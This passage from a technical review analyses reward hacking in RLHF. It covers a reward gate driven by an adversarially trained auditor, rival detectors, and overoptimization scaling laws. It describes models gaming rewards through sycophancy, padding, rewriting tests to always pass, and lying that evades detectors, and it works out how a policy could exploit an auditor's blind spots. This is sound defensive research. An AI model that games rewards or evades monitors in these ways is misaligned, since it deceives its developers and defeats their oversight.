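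| Method | Usual test | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| Random negative examples | 0.58 | – |
| Direct measurement of the preference direction | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| $S$, with the preference directions shuffled | 0.66 | – |
| $C$ alone | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| No selection | 0.74 | – |
| $G$ alone | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Cheats confirmed by a measure of each task | 0.80 | – |
| Full $S = (1-C)G$ | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Most of the benefit comes from $G$, which doesn't use the preference direction. Adding $C$ raised the AUC by 0.04, but $C$ alone was worse than no selection, probably because an answer can depart from the preference direction just by being mediocre or unusual. The direction becomes useful when it helps explain a suspiciously high score. It must also be the right direction, since $S$ with shuffled directions did much worse than $G$ alone.

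Surprisingly, selecting examples with $S$ worked slightly better than using examples the researchers had confirmed as cheats. The examples selected with $S$ may be more instructive, but the difference of 0.02 could also be chance. Either way, the result suggests that developers can train a useful auditor without labelling every cheat by hand, although they still need a trustworthy set of genuine answers.

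The reversed test is the stronger evidence against the shortcut. Direct measurement of the preference direction fell to 0.43, so it ranked cheats above genuine answers more often than not. The full auditor fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, so it must have learned something other than distance from that direction.

The auditor could still have learned a different shortcut, based on who wrote each answer. Its genuine examples came from the preference dataset, while the hacker wrote all the examples of cheating. Beigi and colleagues drew the prompts for both groups from the same source, which stops the auditor from telling them apart by subject, but the answers may still differ in style. In the main detection test, the 500 genuine answers also came from the preference dataset.

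Authorship can't explain the whole result, because the hacker wrote the negative examples under both $S$ and no selection, yet the AUC was 0.82 with $S$ and 0.74 with no selection. A cleaner test would use honest answers and cheats written by the same model. The auditor has to tell these apart when it filters rewards, because all the answers then come from the model in training.

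## Using the trained detector to filter rewards

After the game, Beigi and colleagues no longer need the hacker. They freeze the auditor and train a new policy from the same reference model. The training is ordinary RLHF, except that they scale the reward for each answer by the auditor's estimate that the answer is genuine.

### The reward gate

The scaled reward is

$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = R_\theta(x,y)\, A_\xi(h_{x,y})^{\gamma},$$

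where the exponent $\gamma$ sets how severe the gate is. Suppose an honest answer and a cheat both score 0.9, and the auditor gives them its average estimates for genuine answers and cheats, 0.89 and 0.21. At $\gamma = 2$ the honest answer keeps $0.9 \times 0.89^2 \approx 0.71$, and the cheat keeps $0.9 \times 0.21^2 \approx 0.04$. The policy then trains with PPO to maximise the average gated reward, minus a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.05$.

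Cheats often score higher than honest answers, so the gate has to make up that difference too. If the honest answer scores $R_h$ with an estimate of $A_h$, and the cheat scores $R_c$ with an estimate of $A_c$, cheating pays less only when

$$A_c < A_h \left(\frac{R_h}{R_c}\right)^{1/\gamma}.$$

A more severe gate, meaning a higher $\gamma$, can work with a less certain auditor. Suppose a cheat scores 0.95, while an honest answer scores 0.6 and gets an estimate of 0.89 from the auditor. At $\gamma = 1$, the cheat earns less reward than the honest answer only if the auditor's estimate for it is below 0.56. That threshold rises to 0.71 at $\gamma = 2$ and 0.76 at $\gamma = 3$.

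Honest answers also lose reward, because the auditor is rarely certain about them. The next table shows what share of its reward an answer keeps.

| $\gamma$ | Estimate 0.89 | Estimate 0.60 | Estimate 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Beigi and colleagues tried values of $\gamma$ from 0, which is ordinary PPO, to 8. Usefulness rose with $\gamma$ and then fell. The best value was 2 for sycophancy and length, and 3 for code. They suggest that code needs a stricter gate because manipulating tests is a more severe form of cheating. Another possible explanation follows from the inequality. An honest attempt at a hard programming problem often fails and scores badly, so $R_h/R_c$ is small and the auditor has to be more confident unless $\gamma$ is higher.

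The fall at high $\gamma$ also has a plausible cause in the KL penalty. If the gate multiplies every reward by a constant $c$, the policy maximises

$$c\,R_\theta - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} = c\left(R_\theta - \frac{\beta}{c}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right),$$

which is the same as leaving the rewards alone and dividing $\beta$ by $c$. At $\gamma = 8$ an honest answer with an estimate of 0.89 keeps 39% of its reward, so the penalty weighs about two and a half times as much as it would without a gate. The policy then stays closer to the reference model, and improves less, even where nobody suspects it of cheating.

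The gate can also reverse the ranking of two honest answers. If one scores 0.9 with an estimate of 0.85 and the other scores 0.8 with an estimate of 0.95, the gated rewards at $\gamma = 2$ are 0.65 and 0.72. Because the reward now depends on the auditor's estimate, training pushes the policy to raise that estimate as well as the score.

### Scores below zero

The gate works as intended only on positive scores. At $\gamma = 2$, a cheat with a score of −1 and an estimate of 0.1 ends up with −0.01, while an honest answer with the same score and an estimate of 0.89 ends up with −0.79, so training would favour the cheat.

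This is a practical worry because a reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero. Its training loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. Some researchers deliberately centre the scores. For example, *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives every reward model a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Typically about half of answers would then score below zero, and the gate would give those answers a higher reward for looking suspicious.

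Beigi and colleagues describe no rescaling step. Their detection test uses answers with scores above 0.85 that average about 0.9, which suggests a scale from 0 to 1, but the gate's definition doesn't require one. Scores far above zero cause a different problem. If every score were between 10 and 11, an answer with an estimate of 0.89 would beat one with an estimate of 0.80 whatever their scores, and the reward model would hardly matter. Anyone who reuses the gate has to set the scale first, for example by passing each score through the logistic function $\sigma$, which maps it to a number between 0 and 1.

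### What the gate achieved

Beigi and colleagues tested the gate on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, repeating each experiment with three random seeds. The sycophancy test checks whether a model sticks to a correct answer when the user disagrees. For length, they measured the average number of tokens and ROUGE-L. In the coding task, where the model can see some of the tests, they used GPT-4 to judge which solutions cheat. Pass@1 is the share of problems the model solves on its first attempt, as measured by tests it never saw in training.

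The next table gives the results for Llama-2-7B. All figures are percentages except length, which is in tokens, and ROUGE-L.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length | ROUGE-L | Code gaming | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 41.3 | 148 | 21.4 | 4.2 | 28.5 |
| PPO, no safeguard | 72.4 | 76.8 | 347 | 23.1 | 61.3 | 34.2 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 58.3 | 68.2 | 268 | 22.8 | 48.5 | 31.8 |
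| ODIN | 51.6 | 63.4 | 195 | 23.4 | 42.1 | 33.5 |
| InfoRM | 47.2 | 62.1 | 208 | 23.2 | 39.8 | 33.1 |
| Ensemble of reward models | 52.8 | 64.6 | 224 | 23.0 | 44.3 | 34.0 |
| Removal of unusually high scores | 55.1 | 50.3 | 241 | 22.6 | 46.7 | 32.4 |
| Reward gate | 38.4 | 77.2 | 162 | 24.1 | 19.6 | 35.8 |

ODIN trains a reward model with two outputs, so that one can absorb the preference for length. InfoRM trains a reward model to discard information that is irrelevant to the preference. The method in the second-to-last row drops any answer whose score is more than two standard deviations above the average.

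The gate removed 94% of the sycophancy that PPO had added, 93% of the extra length and 73% of the extra code gaming. It was also the only method that cut cheating while keeping all of PPO's gain in helpfulness, and the others lost 8 to 27 points of that gain. This is what one would expect if the auditor separates cheats from good answers, since the gate then leaves the rest of the training signal intact.

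The gate is still least effective on code. Before reinforcement learning, Llama-3.1-8B cheated on 3.8% of coding problems. PPO raised this to 56.9% without the gate and 18.4% with it. The gate prevented most of the increase, but the model still cheated almost five times as often as it had before training. On the same model, the gate was better at limiting answer length. Answers averaged 157 tokens with the gate, compared with 341 without it and 142 before training, and ROUGE-L rose to 25.0 with the gate.

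The code-gaming rate also depends on GPT-4's ability to recognise a cheat. In the researchers' detection test, GPT-4 was worse than the auditor at telling cheats from genuine answers, so it may have missed some of the cheats that got past the gate. Hidden tests determine pass@1, so it doesn't have this weakness. It rose from 34.2% with PPO alone to 35.8% with the gate, a much smaller change than the fall in gaming, so most of the solutions that stopped cheating apparently didn't become correct.

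Beigi and colleagues also tracked true performance during training. With PPO alone, true performance peaked and then declined while the proxy reward kept rising. The two diverged after about 1,000 steps for code, 3,500 for length and 4,000 for sycophancy. With the gate, they stayed much closer together.

### How good the auditor has to be

The share of reward that cheats keep depends on both the average and the spread of the auditor's estimates. At $\gamma = 2$, cheats with an average estimate of 0.21 would keep 4% of their reward if every estimate were exactly 0.21, but 21% if the auditor fully accepted 21% of them and rejected the rest. For genuine answers, whose estimates average 0.89, the limits are 79% and 89%. So on average a genuine answer keeps at least about four times as much of its reward as a cheat. But training makes the cheats that keep their reward more common, so the policy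 soon stops sampling cheats at random.

The next table shows how much the result depends on the strength of the auditor. It compares several auditors, some of them weakened, by average AUC over the three tasks and by the behaviour of the policies later trained with them.

| Auditor | AUC | Sycophancy (%) | Length (tokens) | Code gaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.82 | 36.4 | 157 | 18.4 |
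| No contrastive loss | 0.76 | 40.6 | 181 | 26.2 |
| Hacker with little reward for evasion | 0.75 | 43.0 | 190 | 29.6 |
| Contrastive loss given too much weight | 0.75 | 42.5 | 205 | 33.8 |
| Auditor's internal representation left untrained | 0.70 | 47.8 | 238 | 42.6 |

A drop in AUC from 0.82 to 0.70 more than doubled code gaming. But the three auditors in the middle have almost the same AUC, and the policies trained with them gamed the coding task 26% to 34% of the time. AUC measures only how an auditor ranks answers, while the gate uses the estimates themselves. An auditor that gives every cheating answer 0.7 and every honest answer 0.8 would have a perfect AUC but make a poor gate, because at $\gamma = 2$ the cheating answers would keep 49% of their reward and the honest answers 64%.

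The auditor's error rates are also a poor guide to the gate's performance, because they imply a higher AUC than the reported one on all three tasks. The reported AUC is 0.82 for sycophancy, 0.79 for length and 0.84 for code, while the error rates for length and code both imply at least 0.89.

### Filtering the reward or repairing it

A gate corrects the faulty reward model's output without changing the model itself. The alternative is to retrain the reward model until it stops overrating the cheats. Bukharin and colleagues, mostly at Nvidia, do this with a system called Adv-RM, which also uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker.

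Their attacker needs a second reward model for comparison. Let $R_1$ be the model under attack, $R_2$ the other one, and $T(x)$ the average score that $R_1$ gives to ordinary answers to prompt $x$. When an answer scores above $T(x)$, the attacker earns

$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y),$$

with $\lambda$ between 8 and 12. When it doesn't, the attacker earns much less. With $\lambda = 10$, an answer that scores 1.5 and 1.0 earns −8.5, and an answer that scores 0.5 and −2 earns 20.5. The attacker therefore looks for answers that $R_1$ rates as better than average and $R_2$ considers terrible.

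The repair takes four steps:

1. The researchers keep only attacks that $R_1$ scores above the threshold and on which the two models disagree far more than usual, by at least 1.96 standard deviations.
2. They pair each attack with an ordinary answer that scores above average, and label the ordinary answer as preferred. No person has to check the pair.
3. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
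4. They attack the new model and repeat the process. After two rounds the attacks no longer succeed.

The attacks exposed crude faults in leading reward models. A 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, a 70-billion-parameter model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a 340-billion-parameter model to answers without punctuation. Human judges, who saw 50 examples for each method, agreed that the attack was worse than the ordinary answer in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively. The paper claims success rates of over 80% for all three, although the last fell just short.

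Policies trained on the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. Their best performance was only slightly higher, so the main benefit is that developers don't need to time the end of training as precisely. The model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, hardly changed (83.3% before and 84.0% after). Two rounds of repair took 672 GPU hours, including the final policy training, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the results worse, probably because the attacks resembled one another.

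Repairing the reward model by retraining can move scores in either direction, whereas a gate only scales rewards down and so can't help a good answer that the reward model scores too low. Once retrained, the reward model also works without a second network beside it. However, Adv-RM depends on disagreement between two reward models, so a cheat that fools both, as skilful flattery might, brings the attacker little reward and never enters the training data. The auditor doesn't need this disagreement because it learns from cheats on a single reward model.

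Nobody seems to have compared Adv-RM with the gate directly. The closest comparison is with a baseline in which Beigi and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model on the hacker's answers. They report far less cheating with the gate than with their strongest baseline. But this baseline is their own, and it lacks Adv-RM's second reward model and repeated attacks.

Pathmanathan and Huang's *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* finds failures by using the reward model's own scores to steer text generation towards answers that the model misjudges, then trains the model on those answers. *IR³* (2026) looks for failures after a policy has been trained. It compares the policy's answers with those of a baseline model, infers the reward that training taught the policy, and estimates how much each feature of that reward contributes to hacking.

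The two older safeguards, a KL penalty and an ensemble, need no attacker. A KL penalty discourages improvements as well as cheats. In the Llama-2-7B results, it removed about 40% of the added sycophancy but also a quarter of the gain in helpfulness.

An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models, in the hope that a cheat will fool only some of them. If three models score a cheat 0.95, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.62. A stricter version also subtracts the models' disagreement, measured as the standard deviation of their scores, which leaves 0.38. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05) among answers from the reference model, but a strong negative one (−0.70) among their attacks. Subtracting it throughout training therefore adds noise to the scores of normal answers, so they use disagreement only to find attacks.

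### From one kind of cheating to another

A developer can't train an auditor for every cheat in advance, so it matters whether an auditor trained on one kind of cheating also catches other kinds. Beigi and colleagues trained a hacker, an auditor and a gated policy on each task, then tested them on the other two. The table's second column shows how many percentage points more the hacker cheated on the new task than the untrained model did. The last column compares PPO alone with PPO plus the transferred auditor.

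| Trained on → tested on | Rise in the hacker's cheating | Auditor's AUC | Effect of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy → length | 27.1 | 0.77 | 347 → 178 tokens |
| Length → sycophancy | 5.6 | 0.75 | 72.4% → 42.1% |
| Sycophancy → code | 24.1 | 0.58 | 61.3% → 48.2% |
| Length → code | 18.4 | 0.55 | 61.3% → 51.6% |
| Code → sycophancy | 22.5 | 0.62 | 72.4% → 54.8% |
| Code → length | 23.3 | 0.59 | 347 → 246 tokens |

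The most surprising result is that cheating learned on one task spreads to others. A hacker trained only on code was sycophantic in 58.7% of cases, up from 36.2%, although it had never been rewarded for agreeing with users. That is a rise of 22.5 percentage points, or 62% in relative terms, though the paper's introduction calls it "22.5% higher". By the researchers' own figures, sycophancy spreads slightly more to other tasks than code gaming does, with an average rise of 25.6 points compared with 22.9, although they say code gaming spreads most strongly.

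They also claim that training a hacker on all three tasks produces more cheating than training on any one. This holds for length, where the rate was 78.1% compared with 52.3%, but for sycophancy and code, the hackers trained on each task alone cheated slightly more.

Similar activations in the reward model help an auditor transfer from one hack to another, but they don't predict which other hacks a policy will learn. Sycophantic and padded answers produce similar activations, and an auditor trained on either detects the other nearly as well as its own. Code cheats produce different activations, and auditors trained on the other two hacks detect them little better than chance. Yet a hacker that learned to pad its answers hardly became more sycophantic, while one that learned to game code became much more so.

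The gate's results between distant tasks look better than the auditors' accuracy would suggest. An auditor with an AUC of 0.58 still cut code gaming by 13 points. But an ordinary KL penalty cut it by almost the same amount, to 48.5%, and did better than the auditor trained on length. The gate may have worked in the same way as the penalty. An auditor that can't tell the answers apart and gives each one about 0.5 would cut every reward to about a quarter at $\gamma = 2$, which is equivalent to quadrupling the KL penalty. The paper doesn't report a control that multiplies all rewards by a suitable constant, which would have tested this explanation.

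Developers can train a single auditor on all three tasks. With this auditor, sycophancy was 39.2%, average length 165 tokens and code gaming 21.4%, close to the results of the three specialised auditors. Covering a known kind of cheating therefore takes little extra work once somebody has trained a hacker on it. From this evidence, there is little reason to expect the auditor to protect against a new, dissimilar kind better than a KL penalty would.

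### Rival filters from 2026

No independent team seems to have replicated the gate, but several others published related filters in 2026. The closest is Wu and Tang's, in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026). They trained small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that ran the tests, so a model could earn full marks by replacing the tests with a line that always reported success.

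Their detector has no adversary and never sees a cheat during its construction. The researchers wrote pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming, one describing a shortcut and the other an honest approach, and used 60 pairs to find the average difference in the model's activations. An answer's position along this direction is its shortcut score. For each answer they compute $z$, the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the average for attempts at the same problem. If $z$ is positive, the reward $r$ becomes

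$$r' = r\,\big(1 - \alpha\, \sigma(z)\big).$$

With the strength $\alpha$ set to 1, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini still cheated 84.0% of the time, compared with 24.9% at $\alpha = 2$. Wu and Tang describe the method as a discount, but at $\alpha = 2$ it turns a positive reward into a penalty whenever $z$ is positive, because $\sigma(z)$ is then above one half and the multiplier falls below zero. A successful cheat earns 3.5 before the adjustment. At $z = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, it keeps 0.94, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest program that runs but fails its tests. At $\alpha = 2$, where the method began to work well, the same cheat gets −1.62 and so earns less than the honest failure.

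The next table gives the percentage of attempts that cheated and the percentage of problems solved when the model could no longer touch the tests.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: cheats | Phi-4-mini: solves | Llama-3.2-3B: cheats | Llama-3.2-3B: solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Fixed subtraction for a high shortcut score | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Penalty from a language model as judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
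| Multiplied reward | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| No access to the tests, no safeguard | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

Multiplying the reward worked better than subtracting from it, which supports the general form of the gate. Wu and Tang explain that multiplication lowers the reward most for high-reward cheats and barely changes it for answers that earned almost nothing. In the last row, the models that trained without access to the tests cheated least and solved the most problems. Wu and Tang point out that restricting access is generally simpler than intervening on a model's activations. To study cheating, they gave the models access to the tests, but they don't recommend running a coding system that way.

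Their score compares an answer only with other attempts at the same problem, so if every attempt involves cheating, those with below-average scores still keep their full reward. An auditor judges each answer separately, so it can reject them all.

Another option is to delete suspicious answers from the training data, but this provides a weaker signal. When a gate cuts a cheat's reward to nearly zero in a group that averages 0.5, the update makes the cheat less likely. A deleted cheat has no effect on the update, and any cheat the detector misses still earns full reward. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) tested this with Qwen3.5-9B on an arithmetic puzzle, where one file contained information the model was told not to read. Deleting the attempts that broke the rule didn't reliably prevent cheating. Other models trained on the same puzzle with a reward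 that included a score from internal activations. These models peeked in at most 0.4% of cases when later tested on chess puzzles. They solved 48% to 60% of the chess puzzles honestly if the score came from the model being trained, and 71% if it came from a frozen reference model. This result favours Beigi and colleagues' choice to read a frozen network.

Deletion can still help in other forms of training. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) detects cheats from an answer's gradients instead of its activations. On a mathematics task with a loophole, ordinary training cut a small Qwen model's true accuracy to 5.7%, compared with 48.4% when trained without the loophole. Fine-tuning with this detector gave higher true accuracy than the other safeguards tested, on both mathematics and code.

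Some cheats can be caught without a learned detector. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the model can cheat only by editing a file, so comparing the file before and after catches every case. A fixed penalty for such edits kept Qwen2.5-7B solving problems honestly. Larger penalties also reduced cheating on other programming tests, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on another. The auditor is more useful for cheats that leave no such trace, like flattery or padding.

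The most careful comparison of detectors, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), gives reason for caution about all of these results. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on coding, medical advice and short biographies, with ten random seeds for each method. In the coding task, a simple penalty from an activation detector or a language-model judge failed in most runs, although both detectors had been accurate before training. The researchers then simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as the real ones or better, even when the real ones were more accurate at the start. This is because a real detector makes the same mistakes repeatedly, so a policy can learn to exploit them, which it can't do with random errors.

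They also worked out that a detector has to make cheating earn less on average than honest attempts. With a simulated detector accuracy of 90%, a cheat in the coding task earned an average of 0.8, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25 because the model solved roughly 35% of the problems at the point where cheating usually took over. If the problems had been harder, honest attempts would have earned less and the same detector might have failed. Wong and colleagues found that adding easier problems reduced cheating with or without a detector. Wu and Tang saw the same effect. Given an easier set of problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back to rewriting the tests, even with no filter on its reward.

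## What happens when the defender can be gamed

The reward gate multiplies a reward model's score by a power of the auditor's estimate, and the policy trains to raise the product. This makes the auditor's estimate a second proxy, standing in for whether an answer is genuine, just as the reward model's score stands in for whether people would like it. Training rewards any answer with a high product, including a cheat that the auditor wrongly accepts.

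A similar problem occurs when attackers that train against a fixed judge win by changing the request. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) attributes this to overfitting to the safety evaluator.

### When a cheat still pays

Under the gate, a cheat earns more than an honest answer when the cheat's estimate $A_c$ exceeds $A_h (R_h/R_c)^{1/\gamma}$. Here $A_h$ is the honest answer's estimate, and $R_h$ and $R_c$ are the scores of the honest answer and the cheat.

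Suppose the honest answer scores 0.9 with an estimate of 0.89, and the cheat scores 1.0. The cheat gets more reward than the honest answer if its estimate is above 0.844 at $\gamma = 2$, or above 0.859 at $\gamma = 3$. So a cheat can get more reward even when the auditor gives it a slightly lower estimate. A larger exponent raises the threshold, but never above 0.89. If the cheat has both a higher score and a higher estimate than the honest answer, it gets more reward at any value of $\gamma$.

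The gate can increase the incentive to cheat. Without it, the cheat in this example gets 0.1 more reward than the honest answer. At $\gamma = 2$, the honest answer's reward falls to 0.713, so the cheat's lead is $A_c^2 - 0.713$, which is more than 0.1 when $A_c$ is above 0.902.

| Auditor's estimate for the cheat | Effect of the gate at $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|
| Below 0.844 | The cheat earns less than the honest answer |
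| 0.844 to 0.902 | The cheat earns more, but its lead is smaller than without the gate |
| Above 0.902 | The cheat earns more, and its lead is larger than without the gate |

### How a rare cheat becomes common

The KL penalty limits how much the policy changes to gain this extra reward. If training could set each answer's probability separately and reached the optimum, the policy would have the same form as AdvGame's equilibrium defender, with each answer's probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times $\exp(R_{\text{gated}}/\beta)$. Beigi and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, so a reward advantage of 0.05 over another answer would multiply an answer's relative odds by $e$, or about 2.7.

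Suppose 2% of the reference model's answers are cheats that score 1.0 and get an estimate of 0.95, and the rest are honest answers like the one above. Under the gate, the cheats get 0.903, which is 0.190 more than the honest answers. This lead multiplies their odds by about 44 and raises their share of the policy's answers from 2% to about 47%. Without the gate, their lead is 0.1, which multiplies their odds by 7.4 and raises their share to 13%.

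The next table shows the cheats' final share for other values of $\beta$.

| KL weight $\beta$ | Without the gate | With the gate, $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3% | 5% |
| 0.10 | 5% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 13% | 47% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | Almost 100% |

This example leaves out the cheats that the auditor catches. Suppose another 10% of the reference model's answers are cheats that also score 1.0 but get an estimate of 0.21, which leaves 88% honest. Without the gate, the two kinds of cheat together grow to 50% of the policy's answers. With the gate, the detected cheats almost disappear, but the undetected ones alone grow to 50%. The totals match only because of the numbers chosen. If undetected cheats made up 0.1% of the reference model's answers instead of 2%, the total would be about 5% with the gate and 45% without it. The gate's value therefore depends heavily on how common undetected cheats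 are in the reference model's answers.

These calculations assume that scores run from 0 to 1, that all honest answers get the same score and estimate, and that training reaches the best possible policy. A real run stops earlier, and a neural network can't adjust each answer separately, so a cheat may spread less than the formula predicts. It may also spread more, because a network that learns one successful cheat may produce others like it. The 2% share is an illustration, since nobody has published the true figure for this auditor.

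Beigi and colleagues report that genuine answers from Llama-3.1-8B kept 79% to 82% of their reward under the gate, while cheats kept 5% to 7%. On average, the gate works as intended. But they don't report the auditor's estimates for the cheats that survived training. High estimates would mean the policy had found the auditor's blind spots, while low estimates would mean training hadn't removed those cheats yet.

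### Was the hacker a stronger adversary?

Beigi and colleagues freeze the auditor while the policy trains because a stable reward makes training more reliable. They also argue that an auditor trained against a hacker explicitly trying to evade it will withstand the milder pressure of ordinary training.

The pressure isn't milder in every respect. The hacker's KL penalty was 0.1, twice the policy's, so the policy can move further from the reference model for the same loss of reward. The two also have different incentives to win the auditor's trust. Suppose an answer scores 0.95 and a change in wording would raise the auditor's estimate from 0.85 to 0.95. The hacker gains

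$$0.5 \log\frac{0.95}{0.85} \approx 0.06,$$

while the policy, at $\gamma = 2$, gains

$$0.95\,(0.95^2 - 0.85^2) \approx 0.17.$$

The policy gains about three times as much as the hacker and is penalized half as much for moving. But the hacker has the stronger incentive for answers that the auditor already distrusts. The two incentives are equal at an estimate of about 0.51 for an answer with this score. The game therefore trained the auditor mostly against pressure to escape strong suspicion, whereas the policy is under more pressure to improve answers that the auditor is already inclined to accept.

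The hacker trained on the gated reward, which the final policy also maximises, had a lower exploit yield than with the usual objective, but it was still 0.44. A policy can therefore learn to cheat under the gated reward, although the KL penalty and the auditor's updates may differ in the final stage.

The most direct test would be to train a new hacker against the finished auditor and count how many confirmed cheats get high estimates. Beigi and colleagues report no such attack. They also don't extend the gated training to see whether cheating returns, or try a policy more capable than their 7-to-8-billion-parameter models. Their evidence for freezing comes from the gated runs, where true performance kept improving or stayed close to the proxy reward. This is good evidence for three known kinds of cheating over one length of training, but weak evidence about a longer run or a stronger model.

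The paper criticises retraining the reward model as a one-time repair that a policy can eventually get around, and contrasts it with the auditor's continuous gating. But a frozen auditor is also a one-time repair, because it scores every answer during training without learning from any of them, just as the retrained reward model does.

The gate worked better than retraining in the experiments. On Llama-3.1-8B, the code gaming rate was 18.4% with the gate and 32.3% with a reward model retrained on the hacker's answers. Adv-RM, a baseline in the main results, had a rate of 36.4%. These results favour the auditor's design, but don't show that it would stay effective for longer than a retrained reward model.

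### How far a learned reward can be pushed

Researchers have studied this problem in reward models for longer than in auditors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the problem measurable by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" reward models learned from the labels. The researchers then trained policies to maximise a proxy model's score and also tracked the gold model's score. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

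With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$. If $r = d/d^*$, the formula simplifies to

$$\frac{R(d)}{R(d^*)} = r\,(1 - \log r).$$

Under this formula, a policy that stops at half the KL divergence at which the gain peaks keeps 95% of the best possible gain, and one that stops at twice that divergence keeps 92%. At about 7.4 times the peak's divergence, the gain is gone.

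Larger reward models and more preference data both improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was no wider. This is somewhat reassuring about stronger policies, but both were GPT-3 models that are small by current standards. A much more capable model may find cheats that neither could have written.

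Gao and colleagues also show why the kind of error matters. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. If $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the true scores and $\sigma_Z^2$ that of the noise, each extra point of proxy score brings an average of

$$\frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Z^2}$$

points of true score. With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind wastes effort but never makes the true score fall, so the observed fall needs another explanation. Errors with a pattern are an obvious candidate, which fits Wong and colleagues' comparison of real detectors with simulated ones that made random errors.

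Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality and found that Gao and colleagues' formula still fitted well. DPO is one of these methods, so using it in a game such as AdvGame doesn't remove the risk.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the source of truth and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion on up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the true gain grows roughly as

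$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimisation brings no more true improvement and may do harm.

The theoretical limit on the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the KL divergence, $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and $M$ is the number of comparisons. If $p$ is 1, 300,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 13.3. Three million support about 15.6, which raises the limit on the gain by 8%. The theory assumes each answer's quality is independent of the others', so it ignores what a model can learn from similar answers. It also concerns preference comparisons, not examples of cheating.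 But if auditors behave similarly, collecting ten times as many examples would allow only slightly more optimisation.

### Training with a lie detector

A lie detector resembles the auditor more closely, since it also reads a model's activations to judge whether an answer is genuine. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what happens when such a detector influences training. They built 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. They trained a simple classifier on 5% of the examples, then used it to help label the rest.

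A truthful answer was worth 1, a lie that the detector missed was worth 2, and a lie that it caught was worth −1. These values represent a developer whose cheap human raters prefer a pleasing lie unless an alarm tells them to send it to a more careful rater. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, the average lie is worth

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t.$$

Lying at random therefore beats telling the truth only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. But policies trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of the lies in the original examples. At a 70% detection rate, random lies would earn an average reward of −0.1. The policies must have learned to favour lies the detector was likely to miss, so it caught a smaller share of their lies than of those in the original examples.

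Honesty was also a possible outcome, even though an undetected lie always earned the most. Three of the trained policies illustrate the difference.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught in the original data | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With DPO, deception stayed below 25% for realistic detection rates. The policy learned from a fixed pair of answers for each question, so it had much less chance to explore than with GRPO, where the policy learns from its own attempts and can discover which lies succeed. Beigi and colleagues train their final policy with PPO, which also learns from the policy's own answers, so the GRPO results are the more relevant warning.

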